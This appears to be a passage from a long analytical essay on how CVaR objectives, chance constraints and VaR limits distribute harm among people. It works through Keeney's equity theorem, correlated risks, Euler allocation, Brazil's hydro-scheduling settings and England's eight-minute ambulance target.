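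A transfer can leave CVaR unchanged at some levels of α. At α = 0, CVaR is the average, which a transfer doesn't change. At a very high α, it may cover only the scenario in which everyone dies, where the total is the same before and after the transfer.

Chance constraints on the number of deaths follow a similar pattern, but only when the limit is far enough from the average. Tang and Tang report that equalising independent risks never lowers the probability of exceeding a whole-number limit at least two deaths above the average, and never raises it for a limit at least two below. A planner who wants to avoid any deaths at all may therefore prefer equal risks, while one who wants to avoid a large number has reason to prefer unequal ones.

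### One certain victim or two people at even odds

The smallest example has two people and an average of one death. The planner can let person 1 die for certain or give each person a risk of one half. In the second case, the number of deaths depends on how the two risks are related.

| Arrangement | Individual risks | Probability of 0, 1 and 2 deaths | CVaR at 0.5 | CVaR at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
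| Person 1 always dies | 1 and 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two independent risks | ½ and ½ | ¼, ½, ¼ | 1.5 | 2 |
| A coin toss picks one victim | ½ and ½ | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both die or both live | ½ and ½ | ½, 0, ½ | 2 | 2 |

Keeney's theorem covers the move from the certain victim to two independent risks. This move equalizes the individual risks, and it doubles CVaR at 0.75 because both people die in the worst quarter of cases. The coin toss also equalizes the individual risks but leaves the total unchanged. The theorem does not apply to the coin toss because its two risks are perfectly negatively correlated.

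Suppose a planner assigns the value u(d) to d deaths. If the planner prefers the two independent risks to the certain victim, then ¼u(0) + ½u(1) + ¼u(2) must be greater than u(1). Rearranging gives ½u(0) + ½u(2) > u(1), so the planner would rather take an even chance of nobody or both dying than accept exactly one death. Keeney concluded that any function u that favours equity must be risk prone, the opposite of catastrophe averse.

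Broome (1982) rejected that conclusion in *Technical Note—Equity in Risk Bearing*, arguing that utility functions of this kind are incompatible with valuing fairness. Someone who wants equal risks but also strongly wants to avoid two deaths would choose the coin toss over the fixed victim. But a function of the number of deaths has to rate the two options equally, since one person dies either way. CVaR of total deaths also rates them equally.

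Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, asked people to compare the certain death of one unidentified member of a population of N with independent risks of 1/N for everyone. Most answers were consistent with catastrophe aversion, although Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, found more evidence against it than for it. With 1,000 people, CVaR at 0.99 is 1 death for the certain death and about 4.4 deaths for the independent risks. Everyone's risk is 1/N in both options, so choosing the single death does not mean choosing a victim whom the planner could name in advance.

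### Correlated risks

Bernard and colleagues examined Keeney's result when deaths can be correlated. They call one distribution of deaths more catastrophic than another if it is a mean-preserving spread of the other. For two people with fixed individual risks, they prove that the distribution becomes more catastrophic exactly when the correlation between their deaths rises, or equivalently, when the probability that both die rises.

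Bernard and colleagues' main example has eight equally likely scenarios. Person 1 dies in four of them and person 2 in two, and the risks are independent. The planner then moves 1/8 of risk from person 1 to person 2, so that each dies in three scenarios. These deaths can be arranged across the eight scenarios in several ways, and the paper compares three. The last column gives the CVaR for each arrangement.

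| | Individual risks | Correlation | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die | CVaR at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transfer | 4/8 and 2/8 | 0 | 3/8 | 4/8 | 1/8 | 1.5 |
| After, with no joint deaths | 3/8 and 3/8 | −0.6 | 2/8 | 6/8 | 0 | 1 |
| After, with one joint death | 3/8 and 3/8 | −0.07 | 3/8 | 4/8 | 1/8 | 1.5 |
| After, with only joint deaths | 3/8 and 3/8 | 1 | 5/8 | 0 | 3/8 | 2 |

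The same transfer can make the total less, equally or more catastrophic. In the equally catastrophic case, the planner changes one scenario so that person 2 dies instead of person 1. The number of deaths in each scenario stays the same, so the change doesn't affect any objective based only on totals.

If the risks remained independent after the transfer, both people would die with probability 9/64, slightly more than the original 8/64. CVaR at 0.75 would rise to about 1.56, consistent with Keeney's theorem. Eight equally likely scenarios can't represent this case, because 9/64 isn't a whole number of eighths.

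Bernard and colleagues also work out how far the correlation has to fall to cancel the effect of a transfer. Let ρ be the correlation beforehand, s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations of the two people's outcomes (√(p(1 − p)) for a risk of p), and s₁′ and s₂′ the same quantities afterwards. With g defined as before, their threshold is:

ρ* = (ρ·s₁s₂ − g) / (s₁′s₂′)

The total becomes more catastrophic if the new correlation is above ρ* and less catastrophic if it is below. The probability of a joint death is the product of the two risks plus their covariance. A transfer raises the product by g, so the covariance has to fall by g to keep that probability unchanged. In the eight-scenario example, g is 1/64 and ρ* is −1/15, so even a weak negative correlation is enough to reverse Keeney's result.

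Keeney's result still holds if the correlation stays the same or rises. A weaker form also holds if person 1 was certain to die or person 2 was certain to live. In those cases, no equalising transfer can make the total less catastrophic, though some, such as the coin toss, leave it unchanged.

With more than two people, the same threshold applies as long as the transfer doesn't disturb the relations among everyone else's risks. Checking correlations pair by pair is not enough to establish this. In one of Bernard and colleagues' examples, three people have risks of 3/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and every pair of risks is uncorrelated. A transfer gives all three a risk of 1/2 and leaves every pair uncorrelated. The variance of total deaths rises from 5/8 to 6/8, but the worst outcome improves. Before the transfer, there is a 1/8 chance that all three people die. Afterwards, either two die or nobody does.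 CVaR at 0.875 falls from 3 to 2, while CVaR at 0.25 rises from 1.75 to 2.

Bernard and colleagues show that if a transfer can also change how other people's risks are related, no general conclusion is possible in a large population, even about the variance. A transfer's direct effect on the variance of the two people's combined deaths lies between −2 and 1, but the effect of changed relations among the others can grow without limit as the population grows.

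Technology can change both individual risks and the correlation between them. Bernard and colleagues give the example of a better car navigation system, which could make accident risks more equal by compensating for differences in driving skill. But a software bug might make all the cars crash on the same day. The system would then increase both equity and the danger of a catastrophe, and much of that danger would come from the shared software.

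### When the planner does not know how risks are related

Planners often have a reasonable estimate of each person's risk but a poor idea of how the risks are related. Blanchet and colleagues study the extreme case, in which the planner knows every individual risk exactly but knows nothing about how the risks depend on each other. The total loss could then follow any of a set of distributions, and it is more ambiguous when that set is larger.

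In the earlier earthquake example, three buildings share two units of protection, and a building's share is its probability of surviving. With protection levels of (1, 1, 0), only the third building collapses. With levels of (2/3, 2/3, 2/3), each building has a one-in-three chance of collapse. The average is still one collapse, but the distribution of the total depends on how the collapses are correlated. If exactly one building collapses every time, CVaR at a level of 2/3 is 1, the same as under (1, 1, 0). If the collapses are independent, it is about 1.9, and if all three buildings stand or fall together, it is 3.

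Blanchet and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. For yes-or-no harms added up into a total, one division of risk is more equal than another if and only if every distribution of the total that is possible under the less equal division is also possible under the more equal one. (If the new set merely permutes the same individual risks, the two divisions count as equally equal.)

One half of the proof generalises the coin toss. In any unequal plan, people can draw lots for the positions. The draw doesn't change how many people die in any scenario, so the distribution of total deaths stays the same, but it averages out the individual risks. With suitable odds, it can produce any more equal division of the risk. If lots decide which of the three buildings goes unprotected, each has a 2/3 chance of surviving, and exactly one still collapses.

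The other half covers the worst possible dependence, where deaths coincide as much as the individual risks allow. The person with the highest risk then dies whenever anyone does, the person with the second-highest risk dies whenever at least two people do, and so on. The probability of at least k deaths therefore equals the kth-highest individual risk. When a planner equalises the risks, those of people lower in the ranking rise, so large death tolls become more likely in this worst case.

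Making individual risks more equal without changing their sum leaves the best case the same, because the risks can always be correlated so that the total number of deaths stays at the whole numbers on either side of its average. Blanchet and colleagues give an example in which risks of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 all gradually move to 0.5. If the planner's loss is the square of the number of deaths, the expected loss rises from 2.9 to 4.5 in the worst case and stays at 2.5 in the best case.

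The next table shows how much the range can matter for the town. It uses the individual risks from plans A and B, so expected harm is always ten people. The figures are CVaR at 0.99.

| How the risks are related | Everyone at 0.01 | Villagers at 0.2, city at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly ten people suffer harm each time | 10 | 10 |
| Independent | 19.3 | 18.0 |
| Everyone at risk suffers harm together | 1,000 (plan A) | 50 (plan B) |

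If each person's outcome is independent of the others', concentrating all the risk on the village lowers CVaR by only about 7 per cent. Keeney's effect always works in the same direction, but it is weak here because it depends on the squares of the individual risks, which are tiny when the risks are small. The large gap between plans A and B comes from the number of people caught in the same flood.

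A planner could also shrink the tail by making people's flood risks less correlated. If the authorities divided the town into twenty districts of 50 people that flooded independently, each with a probability of 0.01, CVaR at 0.99 would fall from 1,000 to about 105. This is still worse than plan B's 50, but it would achieve most of the reduction without changing anyone's individual risk.

### What the ambiguity theorems assume

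The equivalence between equity and ambiguity requires that each harm either happens or doesn't, and that the planner knows nothing about how the risks are related. But flood engineers, for example, usually know at least that neighbouring houses flood together. If the planner can rule out some relations between risks, the more equal plan may no longer have the wider range of possible total losses. Blanchet and colleagues leave the case of partial information open.

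A broader version of their theorem covers losses of any size and other ways of combining them, as long as the combined loss treats people alike and never falls when someone's loss rises. It shows only that, for each distribution possible under the less equal plan, the more equal plan allows one that is at least as bad. It assumes that protection has constant or increasing returns. Vaccination may fit this assumption up to herd immunity, since a later dose can do more to stop an epidemic than an earlier one, but many safety measures probably don't. If the first metre of a levee does more good than the second, spreading the budget evenly may reduce expected harm as well as inequality, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a conflict.

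The choice between plans also depends on the planner's attitude to ambiguity and risk. Blanchet and colleagues consider planners who score a plan by a weighted mix of its best-case and worst-case expected utility. These planners always favour the less ambiguous plan if they look only at the worst case or dislike risk in the number of deaths. They always favour the more equal plan if they look only at the best case or like that risk. The only planners who meet both descriptions are those who never strictly prefer one division of a fixed total risk to another.

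The conflict also depends on adding up deaths. If the planner treats any death as a complete failure, only the probability of at least one death matters. That probability can't be lower than the highest individual risk, so equalising the risks reduces its lowest possible value and leaves its highest possible value unchanged. In the two-person example, failure is certain if one person is sure to die, but 75 per cent likely if each person independently has a one-half risk of death.

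### Fixed victims and interchangeable victims

The second premise is true in Keeney's setting. If the sum of the risks is fixed, and the risks are independent or the dependence between them stays the same, a planner who minimises CVaR never gains by equalising the risks and often gains by making them more unequal. Outside that setting, the premise needs evidence about how the risks depend on each other. For a flood, the planner would have to know which houses flood together under each plan, as well as how often each house floods.

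Even with independent risks, a smaller tail does not always mean a higher maximum individual risk. Blanchet and colleagues compare three people with risks of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to three with risks of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Neither division is more equal by their definition. The second has a CVaR that is no higher at any level, and at the 0.98 level it is 2 instead of 3. Switching to the second division to reduce CVaR would lower the highest individual risk from 0.6 to 0.5, but it would also raise one person's risk from 0.2 to 0.5.

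The random draw in Blanchet and colleagues' proof matters most for the village. For any plan with a fixed victim, there is another that picks the victim at random, gives everyone the same risk and has the same distribution of total deaths. Any tail objective applied to total deaths gives the two plans the same score, so it allows a fixed victim but doesn't require one.

Plan C, the lottery among districts, has the same CVaR as plan B, so in practice the planner has to choose between them on other grounds. Plan B needs floodgates only at the village, not in twenty districts, so it costs less to build. If the planner takes construction costs into account, it will choose plan B, and the village will flood every time.

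## How a CVaR objective prices harm to each person

A planner who picks plan B because its floodgates are cheaper still has to decide how often to open them, which depends partly on how much each extra flood in the village adds to CVaR. Banks solve a similar problem when they work out how much of a portfolio's risk comes from each asset, and their method applies quite directly to people.

### Dividing a portfolio's risk among its parts

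BCBS's *Range of practices and issues in economic capital frameworks* (2009) defines economic capital as the methods that let a bank assess risk and attribute capital to cover it. To attribute capital, a bank has to divide the portfolio's CVaR into a charge for each asset. The standard method, Euler allocation, sets an asset's charge equal to the rate at which the portfolio's CVaR rises as the bank holds more of that asset.

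Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula gives this rate. Write L_i for the loss on asset i and L for the total loss, and suppose the bank enlarges its holding of asset i by a small fraction t. CVaR becomes:

min over c of { c + E[max(L + t·L_i − c, 0)] / (1 − α) }

At t = 0 the threshold c already minimises this expression, so a slight shift in c makes no difference to first order. The only thing left to track is the excess over c. It grows by t·L_i in scenarios where L is above c, and stays at zero in the others. Dividing the change by t gives the charge:

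K_i = E[L_i · 1{L > c}] / (1 − α)

The term 1{L > c} equals 1 when the total loss L is above c and 0 otherwise. If the distribution of L is smooth, L exceeds c with probability 1 − α, so K_i, the tail contribution of asset i, is the asset's average loss in the whole portfolio's worst outcomes.

The charges add up to the portfolio's CVaR by Euler's theorem, because doubling every holding doubles CVaR. Tasche also shows that no asset's charge exceeds the CVaR it would have on its own, and that no other way of dividing CVaR among the assets gives reliable guidance on what to buy. With these charges, if an asset earns more per unit of its charge than the portfolio earns per unit of CVaR, buying a little more of it improves the portfolio's ratio of return to CVaR.

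VaR charges are more erratic, because they depend only on scenarios where the total loss exactly equals the VaR. Holden (2024), in *Some Properties of Euler Capital Allocation*, gives an example with two independent assets that each fail with probability 0.0075. The first loses 200 if it fails, and the second loses 100. At α = 0.99 the VaR of the pair is 100, and a total loss of exactly 100 occurs only when the second asset fails alone. The second asset therefore gets the entire charge, although the first loses twice as much when it fails. The CVaR charges are 150 for the first asset and about 26 for the second.

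### From assets to people

With people in place of assets, K_i is person i's average harm in the scenarios where total harm is worst. A planner makes decisions that change the harm in each scenario, rather than changing the size of a holding, but the same calculation applies. In this general version, the rate at which CVaR changes with a decision is the average rate at which the loss changes in the tail scenarios. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) uses this result to train automated decision-makers.

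In plan A, the great flood exactly fills the worst 1 per cent of cases, so everyone in the town has a tail contribution of 1. In plan B, diversions happen with probability 0.2 and always harm 50 people, so they are tied, but the tail covers a probability of only 0.01. Mohammed and Furman (2026), in *A tale of two allocations*, handle such ties by counting the same fraction of every tied scenario, which here is 0.01/0.2, or 5 per cent. A villager's tail contribution is then (0.2 × 0.05)/0.01 = 1, and a city resident's is zero.

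| | Plan A | Plan B | Village floods every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual risk of a villager | 0.01 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Tail contribution of a villager | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tail contribution of a city resident | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR of total harm at 0.99 | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Expected total harm | 10 | 10 | 50 |

A villager's risk rises a hundredfold across the table, but their tail contribution stays at 1. Raising the village's flood probability from 0.2 to 1 adds 40 units of expected harm but leaves CVaR at 50. Making the floods rarer also does not lower CVaR unless their probability falls below 0.01.

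When ties leave CVaR without a derivative, tail contributions can still be defined, as Emmer and colleagues note, but they no longer predict the effect of a small change. If one more person suffers harm in a quarter of plan B's diversions, CVaR rises from 50 to 51. Partial protection for the village, such as sparing one villager in a quarter of the diversions, earns no credit, because enough diversions that harm 50 people remain to fill the tail and keep CVaR at 50.

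### Why the timing of harm matters

Dividing a person's tail contribution by their individual risk gives the average amount that each unit of expected harm to that person contributes to CVaR. For a villager, this amount is 100 under plan A, 5 under plan B and 1 if the village floods every year.

A CVaR objective can also give zero weight to harm to some people. Suppose that the town adopts plan B and also has a chemical works, which explodes with probability 0.01 and harms 200 city residents. The explosion never happens in a year when the gates open. Explosion years now make up the whole tail, so CVaR is 200. The villagers still lose their homes in one year out of five, but their losses add nothing to CVaR. The planner could let each diversion harm 200 people instead of 50 without raising CVaR.

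If the explosion is independent of the river, one explosion in five happens in a year when the village floods. A villager's tail contribution is then 0.2, the same as their individual risk, and the price is 1. So the objective gives harm unrelated to the town's disasters about the same weight as a planner who minimised the average would. It gives the least weight to harm that falls on people while most others are safe, and the most to harm that falls on everyone together.

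This gives a reason unrelated to land prices for the argument's third premise, that the people who bear more harm are those whose harm adds least to the objective. Two villagers with identical houses and identical risks can contribute very different amounts to the tail if one floods along with the city and the other floods alone. Small groups are at a particular disadvantage because a disaster confined to 50 people can't reach the tail by itself if larger disasters already fill it.

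A common way to train an AI system on a CVaR objective is to run it many times, keep the runs with the worst results and discard the rest, as Luo and Delage (2026) describe in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*. The system therefore never learns from its good runs, a problem researchers call "blindness to success". Luo and Delage add a second term that uses all the data, while *Return Capping* (2025) keeps every run but caps results at a threshold. Both changes are meant to speed up learning without changing what the system ultimately learns to do. The CVaR objective still gives no weight to improving a run that stays outside the tail.

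### The largest exchange rate between expected harms

There is a limit to how much everyday harm a planner would accept to make the tail slightly better, even though the objective gives that harm zero weight. Everyday harm enters the tail once it is large enough, and the objective then counts it.

The harm a person suffers in the tail is part of the harm they suffer overall, so K_i can't exceed r_i/(1 − α), where r_i is their individual risk. Adding this up over everyone shows that CVaR is at most E[H]/(1 − α). CVaR is also never below the mean. If a planner who minimises CVaR is willing to replace plan X with plan Y, it follows that:

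E[H_Y] ≤ CVaR_α(H_Y) ≤ CVaR_α(H_X) ≤ E[H_X] / (1 − α)

The new plan can therefore have up to 1/(1 − α) times the expected harm of the old one. This maximum exchange rate is 20 at α = 0.95 and 100 at α = 0.99, and it grows without bound as α approaches 1, where CVaR becomes the worst-case objective.

Plan A reaches the limit because all its harm falls in the worst 1 per cent of cases. Its CVaR is 1,000, the same as that of a plan certain to harm everyone in the town. A planner who minimises only CVaR would rather harm 999 people for certain than leave the river alone, even though this raises expected harm from 10 to 999. I doubt many people who ask for a cautious planner have this in mind.

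### What adding the mean changes

A planner who minimises a weighted sum of mean and CVaR also counts harm outside the tail. Let w be the weight on CVaR and 1 − w the weight on the mean. One unit of expected harm then adds 1 − w to the objective if it falls outside the tail and (1 − w) + w/(1 − α) if it falls inside. With w = 0.1 and α = 0.99, these values are 0.9 and 10.9, so harm in the tail still counts about 12 times as much as other harm.

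With these weights, the three plans score:

- Plan A: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 109
- Plan B: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 50 = 14
- Village floods every year: 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 50 = 50

The planner now has a reason to keep the gates shut when the river is low, since plan B scores better than flooding the village every year. But if those two extremes are the only options, the planner still floods the village every year, because 50 is less than 109.

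Plan A scores 10 + 990w and certain flooding scores 50 at any weight, so the planner's choice between them switches at w = 40/990, or about 0.04. Below that weight the planner leaves the river alone. Plan B scores 10 + 40w, which is lower than plan A's score for any positive w, so the planner prefers B to A however small the weight. When two plans have equal expected harm, as A and B do, even a tiny weight on CVaR decides between them.

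Brazil, which depends heavily on hydroelectric reservoirs, uses this kind of objective to schedule its power stations. Its models apply the weighted sum to total operating cost over many rainfall scenarios. According to CT PMO/PLD's *Avaliação do nível de aversão ao risco nos modelos computacionais* (2026), a technical committee's report on the models' risk-aversion settings, the CVaR term leads operators to run thermal plants earlier, even when average rainfall would not require it. This raises costs in ordinary years but makes the country safer in a drought.

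The committee's timeline of settings, which CT PMO/PLD (2026) presented in June, makes it possible to calculate how much more a unit of expected cost counts in the tail than outside it:

| In force from | Share of scenarios in the tail | Weight on CVaR | Tail cost relative to other cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | 50% | 0.25 | 1.7 |
| May 2017 | 50% | 0.40 | 2.3 |
| January 2020 | 50% | 0.35 | 2.1 |
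| January 2023 | 25% | 0.35 | 3.2 |
| January 2025 | 15% | 0.40 | 5.4 |

In June 2026, the energy ministry (MME) announced in *CMSE define os parâmetros do nível de aversão ao risco* that the settings would stay the same for 2027. The announcement treats the 2025 pair as equivalent to the 2023 pair, even though the last step looks like a sharp increase in caution, because the operators had switched to a different model of the reservoirs. The same weights can evidently produce different amounts of caution in different models, so a planner can't choose them from the price ratio alone.

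In the committee's tests, a weight of 0.35 was enough to fully meet the target for reserve thermal generation, and 0.40 came closest to the existing level of risk aversion. The objective contains only total cost, and the committee estimated the effect on electricity tariffs separately.

The Brazilian ratios are far below the town's 12, but the default weights in mpi-sppy imply a ratio of 21. A modeller who keeps those defaults has made a fairly strong choice about whose harm counts more.

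### Measuring a group's share of the tail

Mohammed and Furman compare two ways an auditor might measure a group's share of the harm in the tail. One divides the group's tail contribution by CVaR, which gives its share of the total tail harm, so the worst scenarios get more weight. The other averages the group's share of the harm in each tail scenario, so all tail scenarios count equally.

The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose plan B's gates sometimes fail, so that everyone in the town suffers harm with probability 0.001 and the village alone does with probability 0.199. Gate failures then make up a tenth of the worst 1 per cent of cases, and ordinary diversions make up the rest. CVaR is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 50 = 145, of which the village contributes 50. The village's share is about 34 per cent by the first measure but 90.5 per cent by the second, because the villagers are the only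 victims in most tail scenarios.

Mohammed and Furman prove that the gap between the two measures equals a covariance divided by CVaR. The covariance is between total harm and the group's share of it, calculated within the tail. The first measure is higher for groups whose share grows as disasters get worse, as the city's does here. The two measures agree at every tail level only if the group's expected share stays constant throughout the tail.

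The planner will pay to reduce only the first measure. Making the gates perfectly reliable would lower CVaR by 95 and prevent 0.95 units of expected harm. Moving the village to high ground would lower CVaR by only 50 but prevent 10 units of expected harm. If the two projects cost the same, a planner who minimises CVaR fixes the gates. A planner who puts a weight of 0.9 on the mean and 0.1 on CVaR would value moving the village at 14 and fixing the gates at about 10.4, and so would move the village.

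These figures assume that the planner knows the probabilities. In practice planners estimate tail contributions from simulations, and at α = 0.99 only 100 runs out of 10,000 fall in the tail. Tasche cites earlier findings that such estimates are very volatile, and estimates for a small group are likely to be even more so.

### Where the comparison with a portfolio breaks down

A CVaR objective ignores losses outside the tail, which makes sense for an investor who can cover them with gains elsewhere in the portfolio. But a family whose home floods in a good year for the city cannot use the city's good fortune to cover its loss.

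The same difficulty arises in finance when the table's columns are separate firms. *Risk-Consistent Conditional Systemic Risk Measures* (Hoffmann, Meyer-Brandis and Svindland, 2016) points out that adding up profits and losses across institutions treats profits as if they could move from one institution to another, and leaves out contagion, where one firm's loss causes losses at others. *Measures of Systemic Risk* (2015) describes an alternative that adds up only the losses, so that one firm's profits can't offset another's losses.

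Counting only losses would prevent one kind of mistake in the town. Suppose each diversion also gives every city resident a benefit worth 0.1 units, for a combined benefit of 95. A planner who subtracts the villagers' 50 units of harm from that benefit would record the flooding of the village as a gain of 45. A planner who counts only losses would record a harm of 50. But the harm table contained no gains, so plan B's total was already 50, and it still beat plan A. The village loses out because the planner trades one person's harm against another's, and adding up only losses still allows that.

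Another possibility is to calculate CVaR for each person separately and add up the results. Gerard, Leclere and Philpott (2017), in *On risk averse competitive equilibrium*, note that a risk-averse planner has to choose between this and applying the risk measure to the total, whereas a planner who minimises the average gets the same answer either way. They study a market with one producer and one consumer who share the same attitude to risk. If the two can trade contracts that pay out in any chosen scenario, the market outcome is also the best plan for a planner who applies the risk measure to the total. Without those contracts this may not hold, and one of their examples has three different market outcomes.

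So the total is a defensible basis for planning when people can trade all their risks. Villagers can insure a house if an insurer will cover one that floods every five years, but no insurance payout can bring back someone who dies.

Adding up personal CVaRs doesn't protect the village either. At α = 0.99, a person's CVaR reaches its maximum of 1 once their risk is 0.01. Raising a villager's risk from 0.01 to 0.2 therefore adds nothing to the sum, while removing a city resident's risk of 0.01 lowers it by 1. Plan A scores 1,000 and plan B scores 50, as before. Plan C, which draws lots among twenty districts, scores 1,000 because everyone in it has a risk of 0.01. A planner using this rule would strictly prefer plan B, with its fixed victims, to the lottery, whereas CVaR of the total ranks the two equally.

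A better reason for giving extra weight to harms that happen together is that they may do more damage than the same harms would separately. Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues (2010), in *Measuring Systemic Risk*, measure a bank's contribution to systemic risk partly by its losses when the whole system is in its tail, on the assumption that a capital shortage across the sector damages the wider economy. Floods may well be similar. When 1,000 people lose their homes at once, shelters and hospitals can run out of room, which may make each loss worse.

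But a planner who believes this can enter the extra damage in the harm table and minimise the average. Flooding the village every year would then beat plan A only if harm in the great flood counted more than five times as much per person as harm in a diversion. Engineers and doctors could check whether the harm is that much greater, whereas the factor of 100 comes only from the choice of α.

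## Chance constraints and the people left unprotected

A CVaR objective puts extra weight on the worst cases, whereas a chance constraint lets the planner ignore some cases entirely, as long as their combined probability stays within ε. The argument's third premise is that harm falls on people whom the planner loses little by harming or would have to give up a lot to protect. Under a chance constraint, this becomes a claim about which cases the planner will ignore. Finance theory specifies precisely which cases those are for investors, but whether the result applies to people depends on whether ε is a share of the people or of the scenarios.

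### An investor under a VaR limit

*Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) works out what a rational investor does under a value-at-risk (VaR) limit. The investor maximises the expected utility of their wealth on a fixed date, but the probability of ending below a set floor can be at most ε. They can buy insurance against each possible state of the market separately, and a pound paid out in a crash costs more than an equally likely pound paid out in a boom.

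In good markets the investor behaves much as they would without the rule. In middling markets they buy just enough insurance to finish at the floor. In the worst markets, which have a combined probability of exactly ε, they buy no insurance. The rule limits the probability of a shortfall regardless of its size, so the investor saves most by not insuring the states that cost most to insure. The choice of states doesn't depend on the investor's wealth or taste for risk.

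The insurance for middling markets costs money, and some of that money comes out of what the investor would have had in the worst markets. Large losses are therefore larger than they would have been with no rule.

Basak and Shapiro's remedy is to limit the expected loss instead of its probability. Write W for final wealth, F for the floor, and ξ for the price today of a pound in a given state, divided by that state's probability. The investor must keep the cost of making good every shortfall below a cap L:

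E[ξ · max(F − W, 0)] ≤ L

A pound spent on reducing a shortfall lowers the left-hand side of the constraint by a pound, whichever state it insures, so leaving the most expensive states uninsured no longer helps the investor comply. The investor still ends below the floor in the worst markets, but loses less there than with no rule.

For an investor with logarithmic utility, a three-month horizon and a permitted probability of 5 per cent, losses in the worst markets are 1.92 times as large under the VaR limit as under an expected-loss cap of 1 per cent of initial wealth. Across all the settings that Basak and Shapiro tried, the ratio runs from 1.01 to about 16. It depends heavily on how tight the cap is, and falls from 1.92 to 1.31 if the cap is 2 per cent. The VaR limit raises these losses by only 1 to 10 per cent compared with having no rule. So, at least in these calculations, the main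 fault of the VaR limit is that it doesn't reduce the worst losses, and the increase it causes is a smaller problem.

The smaller effect may also depend on checking the limit only once. *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits* models a trader whose firm continually recalculates the VaR limit, which the paper describes as common practice. This trader always takes less risk than an unconstrained one and is less likely to suffer an extreme loss.

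Replacing VaR with CVaR (expected shortfall) does not remove the problem when the limit applies to a single date. Wei (2018), in *Risk management with weighted VaR*, found that CVaR also allows investors to comply while incurring larger losses when losses occur. Because CVaR averages over the tail, investors can insure the cheaper bad states and leave the most expensive ones uninsured. Armstrong (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, considers investors who seek risk once they are losing, and argues that neither measure restrains them. A limit based on a concave utility function, which penalises deep losses more than proportionally, can restrain them even if the function is only slightly curved.

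### When scenarios stand for people

Suppose the rule requires that 95 per cent of people receive some standard of service. Each person then corresponds to a market state, shares of the population to probabilities, and the cost of serving a person to the price of insurance. The mathematics is the same if the planner has one budget, can adjust each person's service separately, and values service to everyone by the same utility function. Under those conditions, the people left below the standard are those who cost the most to serve.

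In the next table, a planner with logarithmic utility has a budget of 1 per person. The standard is 0.8 units of service. Remote households cost four times as much to serve as those in the town centre.

| | Centre (80% of people) | Outskirts (15%) | Remote (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one unit of service | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Service with no rule | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Service if 95% must get at least 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
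| Service if closing every shortfall may cost at most 0.08 per head | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

With no rule, the planner spends the same on everyone. Under the 95 per cent rule, the planner brings the outskirts up to the standard with money taken from the centre and the remote households, who end up with less service than before. Under Basak and Shapiro's kind of cap, the planner still brings the outskirts up to the standard, but also raises the remote households from 0.25 to 0.40.

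Under the rule, the planner leaves out remote households because of what they cost, and can leave out all of them because there are so few. If they made up 10 per cent of the population, a 95 per cent rule would require the planner to bring half of them up to the standard.

Frequent checks protect the investor but would do little for these households. Market conditions change from day to day, while a house at the end of a long road is always expensive to reach, so a planner who has to meet the 95 per cent target every month can leave out the same 5 per cent each time.

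### The eight-minute ambulance target

English ambulance services worked under a rule of this kind. The government told them to reach 75 per cent of calls that might be immediately life-threatening within eight minutes, and from 2002 to 2005 it published star ratings that depended heavily on the result. Bevan and Hamblin (2009) report in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* that the number of services meeting the target rose from 3 out of 32 in 2000–01 to 26 out of 31 in 2004–05. For less urgent calls, which had no eight-minute target, only one service reached 75 per cent in any of those years.

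Health inspectors heard allegations that some services achieved this by stationing ambulances in densely populated areas, at the expense of rural patients. Bevan and Hamblin call that a logical response to the target. It is also what we would expect from the table above, although an allegation is weaker evidence than a record of where the ambulances were. The improvement in the headline figures was mostly real. About a third of services had "corrected" some recorded times by hand, but the inspectors estimated that even the most dramatic corrections added no more than 6 per cent to measured performance.

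The eight-minute cut-off also matches the medical benefit poorly. In a Scottish study that Bevan and Hamblin cite, 6 per cent of cardiac arrest patients whom crews reached within 14 minutes survived to leave hospital. The researchers estimated that arriving within eight or five minutes would have raised this to between 8 and 10 per cent. Survival improves as crews get faster, but a response meets the target only if it takes under eight minutes. A common view among ambulance staff was that arriving in 8.01 minutes and saving the patient counted as a failure under the target.

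A further target limited how badly rural patients could fare by requiring services to reach 95 per cent of the same calls within 14 minutes in urban areas or 19 minutes in rural ones. A service could still meet this target however late it reached the other 5 per cent.

In 2017 the health service changed the measures. For the most urgent patients, NHS England (2017) proposed to collect the mean response time as well as the 90th percentile, "so every response is counted". NHS England's *New ambulance service standards announced* (2017) said that the changes would help reduce the disadvantage to rural patients. The changes also set national targets for about five million calls a year that previously had none. The patients in these calls were often frail and elderly, and sometimes waited six hours or more. A minister later defended combining an average with a 90th percentile as a way to manage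 the long tail of delays, which can particularly affect rural areas, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Ambulance Services*.

Like the expected-loss cap, a mean response time depends on how late an ambulance is. But the cap counts only shortfalls, while the mean also counts time saved on calls that were already fast, so ten city ambulances that each arrive a minute sooner offset one rural ambulance that arrives ten minutes later.

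### Dividing a permitted probability of failure

A joint chance constraint requires the probability that any limit is violated to be at most ε, so no single limit can fail with probability greater than ε. This prevents the planner from leaving anyone completely unprotected, which a 95 per cent service rule allows, but the planner can still decide how to divide ε among the limits.

Engineers developed this risk allocation for vehicles and robots. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) gives the example of a small automated aircraft flying from Provincetown to Bedford in Massachusetts. The passengers accept a 1 per cent chance of failing to complete the stages of the trip as planned, but only a 0.0001 per cent chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. The shortest route passes close to both, so a gust of wind could push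 the aircraft into one of them.

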